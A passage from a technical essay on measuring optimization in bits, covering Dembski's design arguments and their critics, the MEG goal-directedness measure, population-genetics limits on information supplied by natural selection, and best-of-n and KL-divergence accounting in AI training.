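Biologists and mathematicians rejected the inference mainly because of the baseline. Dembski estimated the chance that the parts of the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim, would come together at random. Biologists think selection built it through simpler stages that were already useful, so Dembski needed to estimate the probability of that process instead. Nobody knows how to calculate this probability, but that doesn't make it small. The biologist Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey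 Shallit also objected that Dembski used inconsistent baselines, sometimes calculating probabilities from an event's causal history and sometimes assuming that all possibilities were equally likely.

Dembski replied that Dawkins had smuggled the answer into the program. The program does contain the answer, and Dawkins had already acknowledged that evolution has no distant target. With the engineer Robert Marks, Dembski later measured such help as "active information", the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely a search is to succeed than a single random draw. Dawkins's program has about 133 bits of active information. Dembski and Marks argued that a search this good is rare among all possible searches, so its success needs explaining too.

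That argument applies the disputed baseline to searches themselves, because it assumes that nature was no likelier to provide one kind of search than another. The geneticist Joe Felsenstein has argued that ordinary physics already favors searches that work, since small genetic changes tend to have small effects, which lets selection improve organisms step by step. Dembski also relied on the no-free-lunch theorems, but Wolpert, who helped to prove them, rejected Dembski's use of them.

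One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* joked that it gave supporters of intelligent design a new argument. A high score on the tail measure is evidence that something optimized the outcome, but natural selection is an optimization process too, so the score doesn't support their conclusion. Deciding between selection and a designer requires comparing how likely the outcome would be under each, and that comparison doesn't use the 133 bits.

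### Charging for the goal

Any behavior is optimal for some preferences, so Yudkowsky requires that attributing a goal to something make the total description of events shorter. He calls this saving an "epistemic profit".

Suppose we find the eight-state world in X7 on 20 evenings in a row. Listing the state for each evening takes 3 bits, or 60 bits in total. We could instead say that there is an optimizer and state its preferences, from which the 20 states follow. If it takes 10 bits to state that something always brings about its favorite available state, we still have to state its ranking. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight states without ties, so this takes another 15.3 bits. The total is about 25 bits, which is 35 fewer than the list. After only eight evenings, the optimizer description would not save any bits, because the list would take only 24.

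However, the rule "it's always X7" is shorter still, as with the two-headed coin. Yudkowsky argues that optimization is a better explanation than a mechanical rule when we can predict a narrow final result even after disturbing the system, but can't predict its intermediate steps. Suppose each morning someone makes some of the states unavailable, and each evening the world is in the highest-ranked state that remains. There are 247 combinations of two or more available states. A table of the result for each combination would take about 485 bits, but the 15.3-bit ranking is enough to predict every entry.

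The example also limits the claim that any behavior is optimal for something. Almost all possible tables are inconsistent with every ranking that has no ties. The claim is trivially true only if the preferences can refer to the behavior itself, or if the system is indifferent between outcomes.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the profit depends on the observer. Predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance". A sufficiently powerful mind might not need this stance toward people, because it could predict them as we predict the moving parts of a machine. So the choice of goal raises the same worry about observers as the choice of baseline.

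### When a good result is evidence against an optimizer

Even if we agree on the baseline and the goal, the score doesn't measure how strong the evidence for an optimizer is. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the score to a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To judge that evidence, we also need to know how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer, as the same commenter's example of the one-in-a-thousand outcome showed.

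Suppose an outcome scores between 10 and 11 bits. If outcomes form a continuum, chance produces such a score with probability 1/2,048. An optimizer that always achieves 100 bits would never produce it, so seeing this outcome once rules that optimizer out. If the optimizer breaks down once in a million times and leaves the result to chance, the outcome is still a million times more probable without the optimizer than with it.

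The commenter allowed that the score works as evidence if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. If the possible scores run from 0 to 100, a score between 10 and 11 has a probability of 1/100 with the optimizer, about 20 times its probability by chance. This is 4.4 bits of evidence for the optimizer rather than 10. A score between 50 and 51 gives about 44 bits of evidence. A score between 3 and 4 is evidence against the optimizer, because it is about six times as probable by chance as with the optimizer.

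The philosopher Elliott Sober and others made a similar objection to Dembski. Showing that chance makes an outcome improbable doesn't support design unless a designer would make it more probable. Judging that requires some idea of what the designer would want and be able to do.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and three colleagues follow Dennett in asking how much assuming a goal helps to predict a system's behavior. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their main example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. It moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

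1. Build a causal model of the situation. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a goal to test. Here the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each level of success the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. When there is only one decision, such a policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the mouse becomes more reliable.
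4. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual behavior. Here it is the one that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Using its predictions, we need an average of 0.72 bits to describe each move.
5. Compare this with predicting that the mouse moves at random, which takes 1 bit per move. The goal saves 0.28 bits, and this is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit, the maximum. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are 0.19 for the 80% mouse and 0.69 for this one.) Under the tail measure, getting the cheese counts as 1 bit because its baseline probability is ½. The 80% mouse would average 0.8 bits, and a mouse that moved at random would average 0.5 bits, although its MEG is zero.

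In general, if $\pi$ is the system's actual policy,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} E_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log_2 \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

The sum is over the system's decisions $D$. For each decision, $o_D$ is what the system observes before acting and $n_D$ is the number of available actions. The maximum is over the policies $\pi'$ from step 3.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The highest possible score is the sum of $\log_2 n_D$ over all the decisions, where $n_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$, so a system that makes ten decisions with four options each can score up to 20 bits. Larger problems allow higher scores because they provide more evidence about the system's goals.

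A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since its behavior is equally unlikely to be an accident. The paper suggests making the score negative in such cases if we want to distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

MEG's baseline is random action, so adding an option can raise an agent's score even if the agent never uses it. If we give the perfect mouse a third option, such as standing still, its score rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even if it never stands still. The tail measure has the same weakness, since it rose when we enlarged a printer's range.

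### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know a system's goal, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. For the mouse, the class might be all utility functions that depend only on whether it gets the cheese. Scale and zero point don't matter, so these reduce to just three goals: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring.

The class of utility functions must be limited in some way. If it includes every utility function over the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The paper therefore warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. Yudkowsky and Kosoy solve the same problem by penalizing complicated goals. MEG has no such penalty, but someone has to choose which variables the goals can concern.

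One theorem makes this choice less demanding. If a system can affect something distant only through something nearer, then its MEG for the nearer thing, considering all goals about it, is at least as high as its MEG for the distant one. For example, if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then an agent with goals for next week will also appear to have goals for tomorrow, so we can find evidence of goals without looking arbitrarily far ahead.

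MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other while avoiding the cliff between them along the top row. Wind often pushes it one square closer to the cliff. In the first experiment, they took a good policy and replaced some of its moves with random ones. The agent's MEG for the environment's reward was 2.4, in the paper's units, when 10% of the moves were random, 0.20 at 50%, and almost zero at 80%. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behavior. The resulting scores were higher, 26.1 at 10% and 2.9 at 50%, but also fell as more moves became random.

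The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably reflects how the agent made mistakes. It moved randomly as often next to the cliff as anywhere else, while the policies in step 3 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent can therefore pursue a goal quite well and still get a low score if its mistakes don't fit the model.

In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal area was one, two, three or four squares long.

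| Length of goal area | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that easier goals give lower scores, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies achieve it. The overall trend supports this, although the score rose slightly from three squares to four. The scores in the last column stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which is consistent with those being its only goals. For the one-square goal, the search gave a lower score than the true reward did, though in principle it could have found that reward. This is consistent with their warning that the search gives only a lower limit.

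These tests are small, and the method has practical limits. It requires running many policies in the system's environment, so records of past behavior aren't enough, and the calculation may be infeasible for large problems. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different situations. A low score may mean only that we tested the wrong goal.

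### Criticism and later work

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching. MEG gives a score of zero here, which seems acceptable for a measure of evidence, because the mouse's behavior provides none. But we can't infer from that score whether the mouse wants cheese.

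Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Behavior that fits one of these goals often fits the others, and we can't test every variation. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation can quickly become intractable.

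Looking inside the system doesn't easily solve these problems either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its parameters. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that very different parameters can produce the same goal. The test was narrow, though, and they acknowledge that the classifier itself may have been inadequate. It also used only the networks' parameters, not their internal activity while running.

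Other recent work tries to separate goals from ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method, by Tom Everitt and others, that first tests what a language model can do and then measures how fully it uses those abilities to pursue a given task. A model that fails for lack of ability would then not count as lacking the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. The tests include changes to the environment and tasks with several goals, which can help distinguish goals that look the same in ordinary conditions.

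Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. This is probably right, but it doesn't make the measurements arbitrary. Once people agree on the variables, the environment and the class of goals, the remaining questions have definite answers.

### Making two measurements comparable

Two tail-measure scores are easiest to compare if they use the same ordering of outcomes, chosen before anyone looks at the results. The outcomes should also be described at the same level of detail, or one system may score higher because of trivial differences. With a shared ordering, changing the baseline can change the gap between the scores of two definite outcomes, but the better outcome never scores lower.

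For example, suppose one program produces the whole line from *Hamlet* and another gets 27 of its 28 characters right. There are 729 strings with at least 27 correct characters. Against random typing, the first program scores 133.1 bits and the second 123.6, a gap of 9.5. If the baseline is instead a careless typist who copies the line and gets each character wrong 10% of the time, the scores are 4.3 and 2.2 bits, a gap of 2.0. The first program scores higher either way, but "9.5 bits better" means little unless we name the baseline.

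So if the size of the gap matters, both scores also need the same baseline. The most defensible method is to start both systems in the same situation, with the same resources and deadline, and then replace each with the same stand-in. The right stand-in depends on the question. Leaving the system out shows what its presence adds, a blind policy shows what its observations add, and, for an AI system, a base model shows what further training adds. The experimenter should also specify what varies between trials, as with the tidying robot.

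Different goals are a bigger obstacle. A measure based on results can give one of two otherwise identical agents a higher score just because its goal is achievable, as with Armstrong's sonnet writers. One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that we should compare agents only when they have the same utility function. One response was that a measure could still work well for any single goal, although comparisons between different goals can be unfair.

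If we can change the agents' goals, we can avoid the problem by giving both agents the same tasks. If we can't, as with natural selection, we can still use a shared baseline to measure how improbable each achievement was, but not to determine which process would do better if they had the same goal. MEG scores depend on the number of decisions and the options available at each, so comparing them fairly also requires giving both systems the same decisions in the same environment and testing them for the same class of goals.

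## How many bits natural selection supplies

Since 1961, geneticists have been counting the bits that natural selection supplies, longer than anyone has for any other real optimization process. Their estimates range from a few hundredths of a bit per generation to thousands of bits, partly because they have counted different things.

### What there is to count

A bacterial genome with 5 million sites, each occupied by one of the four DNA bases, is one of 4<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible sequences. The improbability of assembling that exact sequence by chance is therefore 10 million bits, or two bits per site. Arguments from specified complexity start from a baseline like this. But any other sequence of the same length, including a useless one, is just as improbable, so we can learn nothing about selection from this figure.

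A genome also holds information about its environment. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, give the example of a cactus, whose form suggests that the local climate is dry. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) proposes studying how this kind of information grows, in the hope of finding general principles that debates about "complexity" have missed. A simple estimate counts the sites where a change would lower fitness and allows two bits for each. At least 7% of the human genome's 700 megabytes consists of such sites, which gives at least 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books.

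Peck and Waxman argue that this method is unreliable because genes interact. They consider a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and evolves until no single change would improve it. If every site affects how all the others work, the bacterium gets stuck after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further change would lower its fitness, so the method counts all 10 million bits, even though selection has altered only one site in about 300,000. Someone who knew the starting genome could list the changes in roughly 400 bits. If sites don't interact, selection eventually puts the best base at every site. Real genomes lie between these two extremes.

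Most of the literature is about how many bits selection adds in each generation. We can't work out this rate from either the improbability of a genome or the information it holds.

### At most one bit per generation without sex

Suppose an asexual population stays the same size, each parent has two offspring, and half of the offspring survive to breed. One organism in 1,024 has a particular genotype. If survival is random, the genotype's expected share of the population stays the same. If every carrier survives, the share doubles. It can't grow faster than that, because each carrier has only two offspring. The genotype therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to the whole population. An initial share of one in 1,024 corresponds to ten bits, so selection supplies at most one bit per generation.

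Mutation doesn't change this limit. An asexual organism has a single line of ancestors, and mutations arise along that line at the same rate with or without selection. Each round of selection can at most double the probability of any particular line. After $T$ generations, then, for every genotype $g$,

$$\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{selection}}(g)}{P_{\text{random survival}}(g)} \le T.$$

If only one offspring in eight survives, the limit rises to three bits per generation. Real populations fall short of this limit because many deaths are due to chance. The argument for this limit fails for sexual species because different parts of a genome come from different ancestors.

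### Haldane's deaths and Kimura's bits

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Unless selection is very intense, the total doesn't depend on its strength, because weaker selection kills fewer organisms per generation but takes more generations. Haldane put the typical total at about 30 times the number of organisms in a generation. If selection removes a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes about 300 generations. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow discuss an objection by the mathematician William Feller, who thought the true number of deaths might be much lower because Haldane had neglected the resulting changes in population size.

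Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted this cost into bits. Kimura defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, which is the same form as the tail measure. The conversion is easiest to see in organisms with one copy of each gene. Suppose a better version has a share $p$ of the population, and selection kills a small fraction $s$ of the organisms without it. The deaths are a fraction $s(1-p)$ of the population, and $p$ grows by the same fraction. Each doubling of $p$ is one bit, so it costs deaths equal to about $\ln 2$, or 69%, of a generation, whatever the value of $s$. If selection costs a fraction $L$ of each generation, the gain is

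$$\frac{L}{\ln 2} \text{ bits per generation.}$$

Kimura took $L$ to be 0.199, a value derived by assuming that evolution minimizes such costs. This gives about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated a total on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> bits, or 12.5 megabytes, for the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. That total corresponds to roughly one generation a year.

This total assumes that evolution always ran at Kimura's standard rate. It also can't be checked by counting how many bases have changed, because neutral changes spread by chance and selection supplies no bits for them. In 1968 Kimura estimated that mammals had replaced one base pair about every two years, far faster than Haldane's figure allowed, and concluded that most replacements were neutral.

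### Worden's speed limit

Robert Worden extended the limit to sexual species in a 1995 paper. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) restates and defends the result. Worden counts information in an organism's traits, not its DNA. A species in which every member has blue eyes has one more bit of "genetic information in the phenotype" than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights around the same average also adds one bit. Biologists can always find new traits to measure, so a species has no absolute total, but we can compare two species or two generations.

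If each pair of parents has an average of $N$ offspring, Worden's long-run limit is about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation, which is one bit for 4 offspring and three for 16. The limit applies to all traits combined. A species can exceed it briefly. For example, if moles had lost their eyes but kept the genes for making them, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

Actual rates may be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It can't appear all at once, since only one individual in 2<sup>40</sup> would have the right traits by chance. So Worden divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right traits. Their descendants need about 130 generations to become half the population, and then the next stage can begin. The whole organ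 takes 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, even without counting the time needed to find useful mutations.

The example assumes that the stages happen one after another. If the ten improvements were useful in any order, a sexual population could spread them all at the same time and combine them through mating. The organ would then evolve in about 130 generations, at a rate of 0.3 bits per generation. Sex could speed up evolution in this way, but the rate would still be below Worden's limit.

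### MacKay and the advantage of sex

The physicist David MacKay found a much larger advantage for recombination in 1999. In MacKay's model, a genome has $G$ sites, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good sites. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one good site per generation. If variation comes from recombination, in which each child gets a mixture of its parents' genes, the gain is on the order of $\sqrt{G}$.

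Suppose $G$ is 100 million and the first genomes are random. Organisms then have 50 million good sites on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$, or 5,000. If the better half survives, the survivors average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 4,000 more good sites. Without sex, their offspring are near-copies of them, and selection soon uses up the variation. With sex, reshuffling the genes restores most of the spread, and the next generation can gain almost as much again.

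Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd, arguing that fitness is at least a product of many factors because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works. But multiplication alone doesn't weaken MacKay's result. If each good site multiplies fitness by 1.01, the organisms with the most good sites are still the fittest, and the same half survives. Worden has a stronger argument, which is that complex organs need many parts to fit together, and a single wrong part may make the rest useless. In that case, selection can't improve the sites one by one. The dispute therefore depends on how much of evolution involves traits with many small, separate genetic influences, such as height, and how much involves all-or-nothing combinations.

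MacKay and Worden also use "bits" differently. MacKay counts good sites, which is not a measure of improbability. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), offers a way to convert one into the other. Watkins imagines a geneticist named Alice who sends messages from prison by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies to breed for many generations and then releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information Alice could send is the channel capacity from her choice of breeding rule to the genome of a single fly. If each of $G$ sites ends up as she intended with probability $p$, independently of the others, Bob receives

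$$G\,(1 - H(p)) \text{ bits,}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of each site.

In MacKay's model, the first round of selection raises $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.50004. By Watkins's formula, the 4,000 extra good sites amount to only 0.46 bits. After 100 generations, $p$ is about 0.504 and the total is about 4,600 bits, an average of 46 per generation. The total grows this quickly because doubling the distance of $p$ from one half quadruples the information. A sexual population can therefore gain far more than one bit per generation, though not in the first generation, and the gain is smaller than the count of good sites suggests.

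### Yudkowsky's bound on the genome

Selection also has to protect what it has already gained, because copying errors constantly damage it. Yudkowsky used this fact in 2007 to calculate the largest genome that selection could maintain. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reasons as follows:

1. Selection supplies mammals with about one bit per generation.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death, whether it is severe or mild. A mutation with a 0.01% chance of killing its carrier will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one.
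3. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10<sup>8</sup> per generation, so a genome with more than about 10<sup>8</sup> meaningful bases would gain harmful mutations faster than selection could remove them.
4. At two bits per base, the meaningful part of the human genome is at most 25 megabytes.

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so it would have to be almost entirely junk.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that many more bits of a genome might be useful than the few selection had chosen. The chosen bits could interact with random ones, just as a few corrections to a computer program can change what the rest of it does. Yudkowsky agreed that events such as the copying of a gene can quickly add many meaningful bases, but answered that each base still needs protection against copying errors. Aaronson accepted that this argument was stronger than he had first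 thought, but added that some genes might compensate for errors in others, like an error-correcting code. He doubted that this mattered in real biology.

Another commenter gave an example of how one death could remove several mutations. Suppose an animal has four copies of an essential gene and needs only one that works. It dies only if all four are broken, so its death removes four harmful mutations from the population.

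Yudkowsky also wrote a simulation to check the bound, but it didn't produce the expected result. Each pair of parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, another participant, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information the population could maintain scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

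A summary of the discussion on LessWrong identifies the mistake. Removing a mutation may require a death, but one death can remove many mutations, because organisms with more harmful mutations than average are more likely to die. If all 3 billion bases mattered, each child would have about 30 new harmful mutations. If the average organism carries $M$ harmful mutations and mating is random, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{M}$, so eliminating the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by $0.8\sqrt{M}$. This offsets the 30 new mutations when $M$ is about 1,400, so the population could keep its genome almost intact, with about that many errors among 3 billion bases. An asexual population couldn't do this by preserving perfect copies, because only about one child in 10 trillion would have no new mutations.

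Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation in a note added to the essay. He still believed that evolution has some limit on speed and complexity, since we don't see species gaining thousands of bits per generation. The correction doesn't prove that the human genome holds more than 25 megabytes, because the simulation assumed that the least fit half always dies. That removes mutations much more efficiently than real selection, where luck plays a large part.

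Watkins proved similar results for breeding. Let $u$ be the probability that a mutation flips a site. If selection keeps half the population and maintains identical copies of one genome, that genome can hold at most $0.69/u$ bits. With sexual reproduction, a very long genome can hold about $0.11/u^2$ bits, although selection determines each site only weakly. For a mutation rate of one in 1,000, the two figures are about 690 and 115,000 bits. The larger figure requires a population of more than about $1/(4u)$, or 250 here. Without sexual reproduction, a population of $N$ organisms can maintain only on the order of $\log N / u$ bits, however strong the selection.

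### Accumulating and maintaining information

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives a more general treatment. It compares a population under selection with one that evolves with the same size and mutation rate but without selection. The information that selection has supplied is the KL divergence of the distribution with selection from the distribution without it. These distributions can describe the frequencies of all the genotypes in the population, the genotype of one randomly chosen organism, or a trait of that organism. If selection fixes $n$ bases exactly and leaves the others random, the genotype has $2n$ bits. The trait can't have more information than the genotype, because its information comes from the genes, and the genotype can't have more than the population. Biologists can therefore use an easily measured trait to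 get a lower limit on the information in the genome.

Hledík and colleagues measure the cost of selection, $C$, as the KL divergence between the parents that selection picks and parents picked at random. If half of the population produces all the offspring, the cost is one bit per generation. They prove that the information in the population's genotype frequencies can't grow by more than

$$kN\langle C\rangle$$

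bits per generation, where $\langle C\rangle$ is the expected cost, $N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. This is about $N$ times as high as the early limits for the same cost.

The early limits were so low because they were derived as if evolution were deterministic. Suppose a beneficial mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. It has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to the whole population by luck alone. Selection can guarantee this in one generation by letting only the mutant reproduce. That supplies log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits. Much weaker selection, which raises the mutation's chances only slightly above 1%, can supply up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its effect is to speed up the mutation's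 spread, which doesn't change the final result.

Hledík and colleagues consider a hypothetical sexual population with an effective size of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits per generation. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, enough to fill 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in its direction would have undone earlier gains.

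Maintaining information also costs something, because selection has to keep removing new mutations. If $\mu$ is the mutation rate, strong selection on separate sites maintains about $\ln 2/\mu$ bits per unit of cost. Weak selection maintains up to

$$\frac{N}{\mu(1+4N\mu)}$$

bits per unit of cost. For a mutation rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, the formulas give:

| Population size | Strong selection | Weak selection |
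|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 1 million | 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 100 million | 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Unlimited | 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

The strong-selection figure is close to the limit of 10<sup>8</sup> bases that Yudkowsky calculated, and it doesn't increase in larger populations. The weak-selection figure at first rises in proportion to population size and then levels off at $1/(4\mu^2)$, the same inverse square that appeared in Wei Dai's simulation. Even for a population of 10,000, this figure is far more than the 6 billion bits that the human genome can hold, so something else must set the limit.

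A site under weak selection holds very little information, but many such sites together can hold a lot. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites that influenced a single trait. Selection kept the better version at each site only about 67% of the time, which is worth 0.088 bits per site, or 88 bits for the trait. Maintaining that information took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Maintaining it in 88 strongly selected sites would take about 50 times as much.

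The simulation let genes recombine freely. When the researchers turned recombination off, the population maintained less information for the same cost. Strong selection also reduced the benefit of sex, because good genes were lost when they occurred alongside bad ones. Hledík and colleagues give no general upper limit on how much information selection can maintain, and they don't estimate the total for any real species. They suggest that the regions of human DNA under detectable selection, less than 15% of the genome, probably hold less than two bits per base, while the rest could hold a lot of information spread thinly over many sites. *Genetic information and biological optimization*, a thesis that includes this work, identifies population size and variation in fitness as the main quantities that control both the accumulation and the maintenance of information.

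Peck and Waxman's more recent proposal, "reproductive information", starts from the fitness of each possible type of organism in a given place. It measures how much taking natural selection into account reduces our uncertainty about which type we will find there. By this measure, an organism provides roughly as much information about its environment as the environment provides about the organism. Because the types can be traits instead of genotypes, the measure might also apply to groups, such as insect colonies. It avoids counting sites, which is an advantage when genes interact strongly, but it requires knowing the fitness of types that may never have existed.

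### How the figures depend on the baseline

The improbability of a whole genome depends most on the baseline. In Peck and Waxman's model with strong interactions, the bacterium's 10 million bits fall to about 400 if we start from the ancestral genome instead of random bases. If the baseline includes selection, the figure may be close to zero, as it was for Dawkins's program.

Hledík and colleagues' figures depend on what mutation would do without selection. Selection that always keeps the base A at a site supplies two bits if mutation alone would make all four bases equally likely there, but only 0.51 bits if mutation alone would put A there 70% of the time. Yudkowsky's conversion of 10<sup>8</sup> bases into 25 megabytes assumes that all four bases are equally likely, although the number of bases doesn't depend on that assumption. Worden's figures are changes from one population to another,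 so they depend on which two we compare.

For a sexual population, the number of bits selection supplies per generation depends on the baseline. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky couldn't see how killing half of a well-mixed population could add more than one bit to its gene frequencies. In MacKay's model, that limit holds if we compare each generation with the one before it, because every round of selection then supplies about 0.46 bits. But if we compare the hundredth generation with a population that has evolved without selection from the beginning, the total is 4,600 bits, not 46. The small shifts at each site all go in the same direction, and the divergence grows with the square of their sum. In an asexual population, the limit of one bit per generation holds with either baseline.

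## How many bits selection and training supply in AI systems

AI researchers still have the model from before selection or further training, so they can sample from this baseline as often as they like and compute how many bits each later step supplies. Biologists instead have to model how a population would have evolved without selection.

### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

The simplest selection method is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. Suppose $n$ is 16 and scores are continuous, so no two answers tie. We can count the bits in three ways.

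The first is to count the candidates, which makes the choice worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

The second is the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. All $n$ answers fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the best one has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities:

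$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best answer. With 16 answers this is 1.835 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) The divergence is therefore 2.65 bits.

The third is the expected tail measure. A random answer does at least as well as the selected one with probability $1-u$, so the selected answer scores $-\ln(1-u)$ nats. For one random answer, this quantity behaves like the life of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment and lasts one hour on average. Selecting the best answer is like waiting for the last of 16 bulbs to fail. The first failure takes 1/16 of an hour on average, the next another 1/15, and so on. The total is the harmonic number

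$$H_{16} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 3.381 \text{ nats},$$

or 4.88 bits.

A process that always lands at random in the top sixteenth of answers has a KL divergence of exactly 4 bits. Best-of-16 has a lower divergence because it misses the top sixteenth 36% of the time. The tail measure is higher because it scores each answer by its own position, and every answer inside the top sixteenth scores more than 4 bits. It also counts luck as optimization, even when there is no selection.

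| Answers drawn | log₂ n | KL divergence (bits) | Expected tail measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.58 | 6.84 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

For large $n$, the divergence approaches 1.44 bits below log₂ n, and the tail measure approaches 0.83 bits above it. All three quantities then grow by one bit each time $n$ doubles, so the choice among them matters most when there is little selection.

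Researchers often use the KL formula for best-of-n without checking that it applies. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and "yes" scores higher, best-of-16 almost always returns "yes". The true divergence is just under 1 bit, and more draws cannot raise it above 1, although the formula's value keeps growing.

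The formula is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For 16 answers and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.001 bits. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ answers beats a fresh answer from the same model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for $n = 16$.

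### KL divergence as a budget

The number of answers that best-of-n selection needs grows quickly with the divergence, and a divergence of 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers to each question. To go further, developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. This method has no set of candidates to count, but we can still calculate the divergence of the trained model's answers from the original model's.

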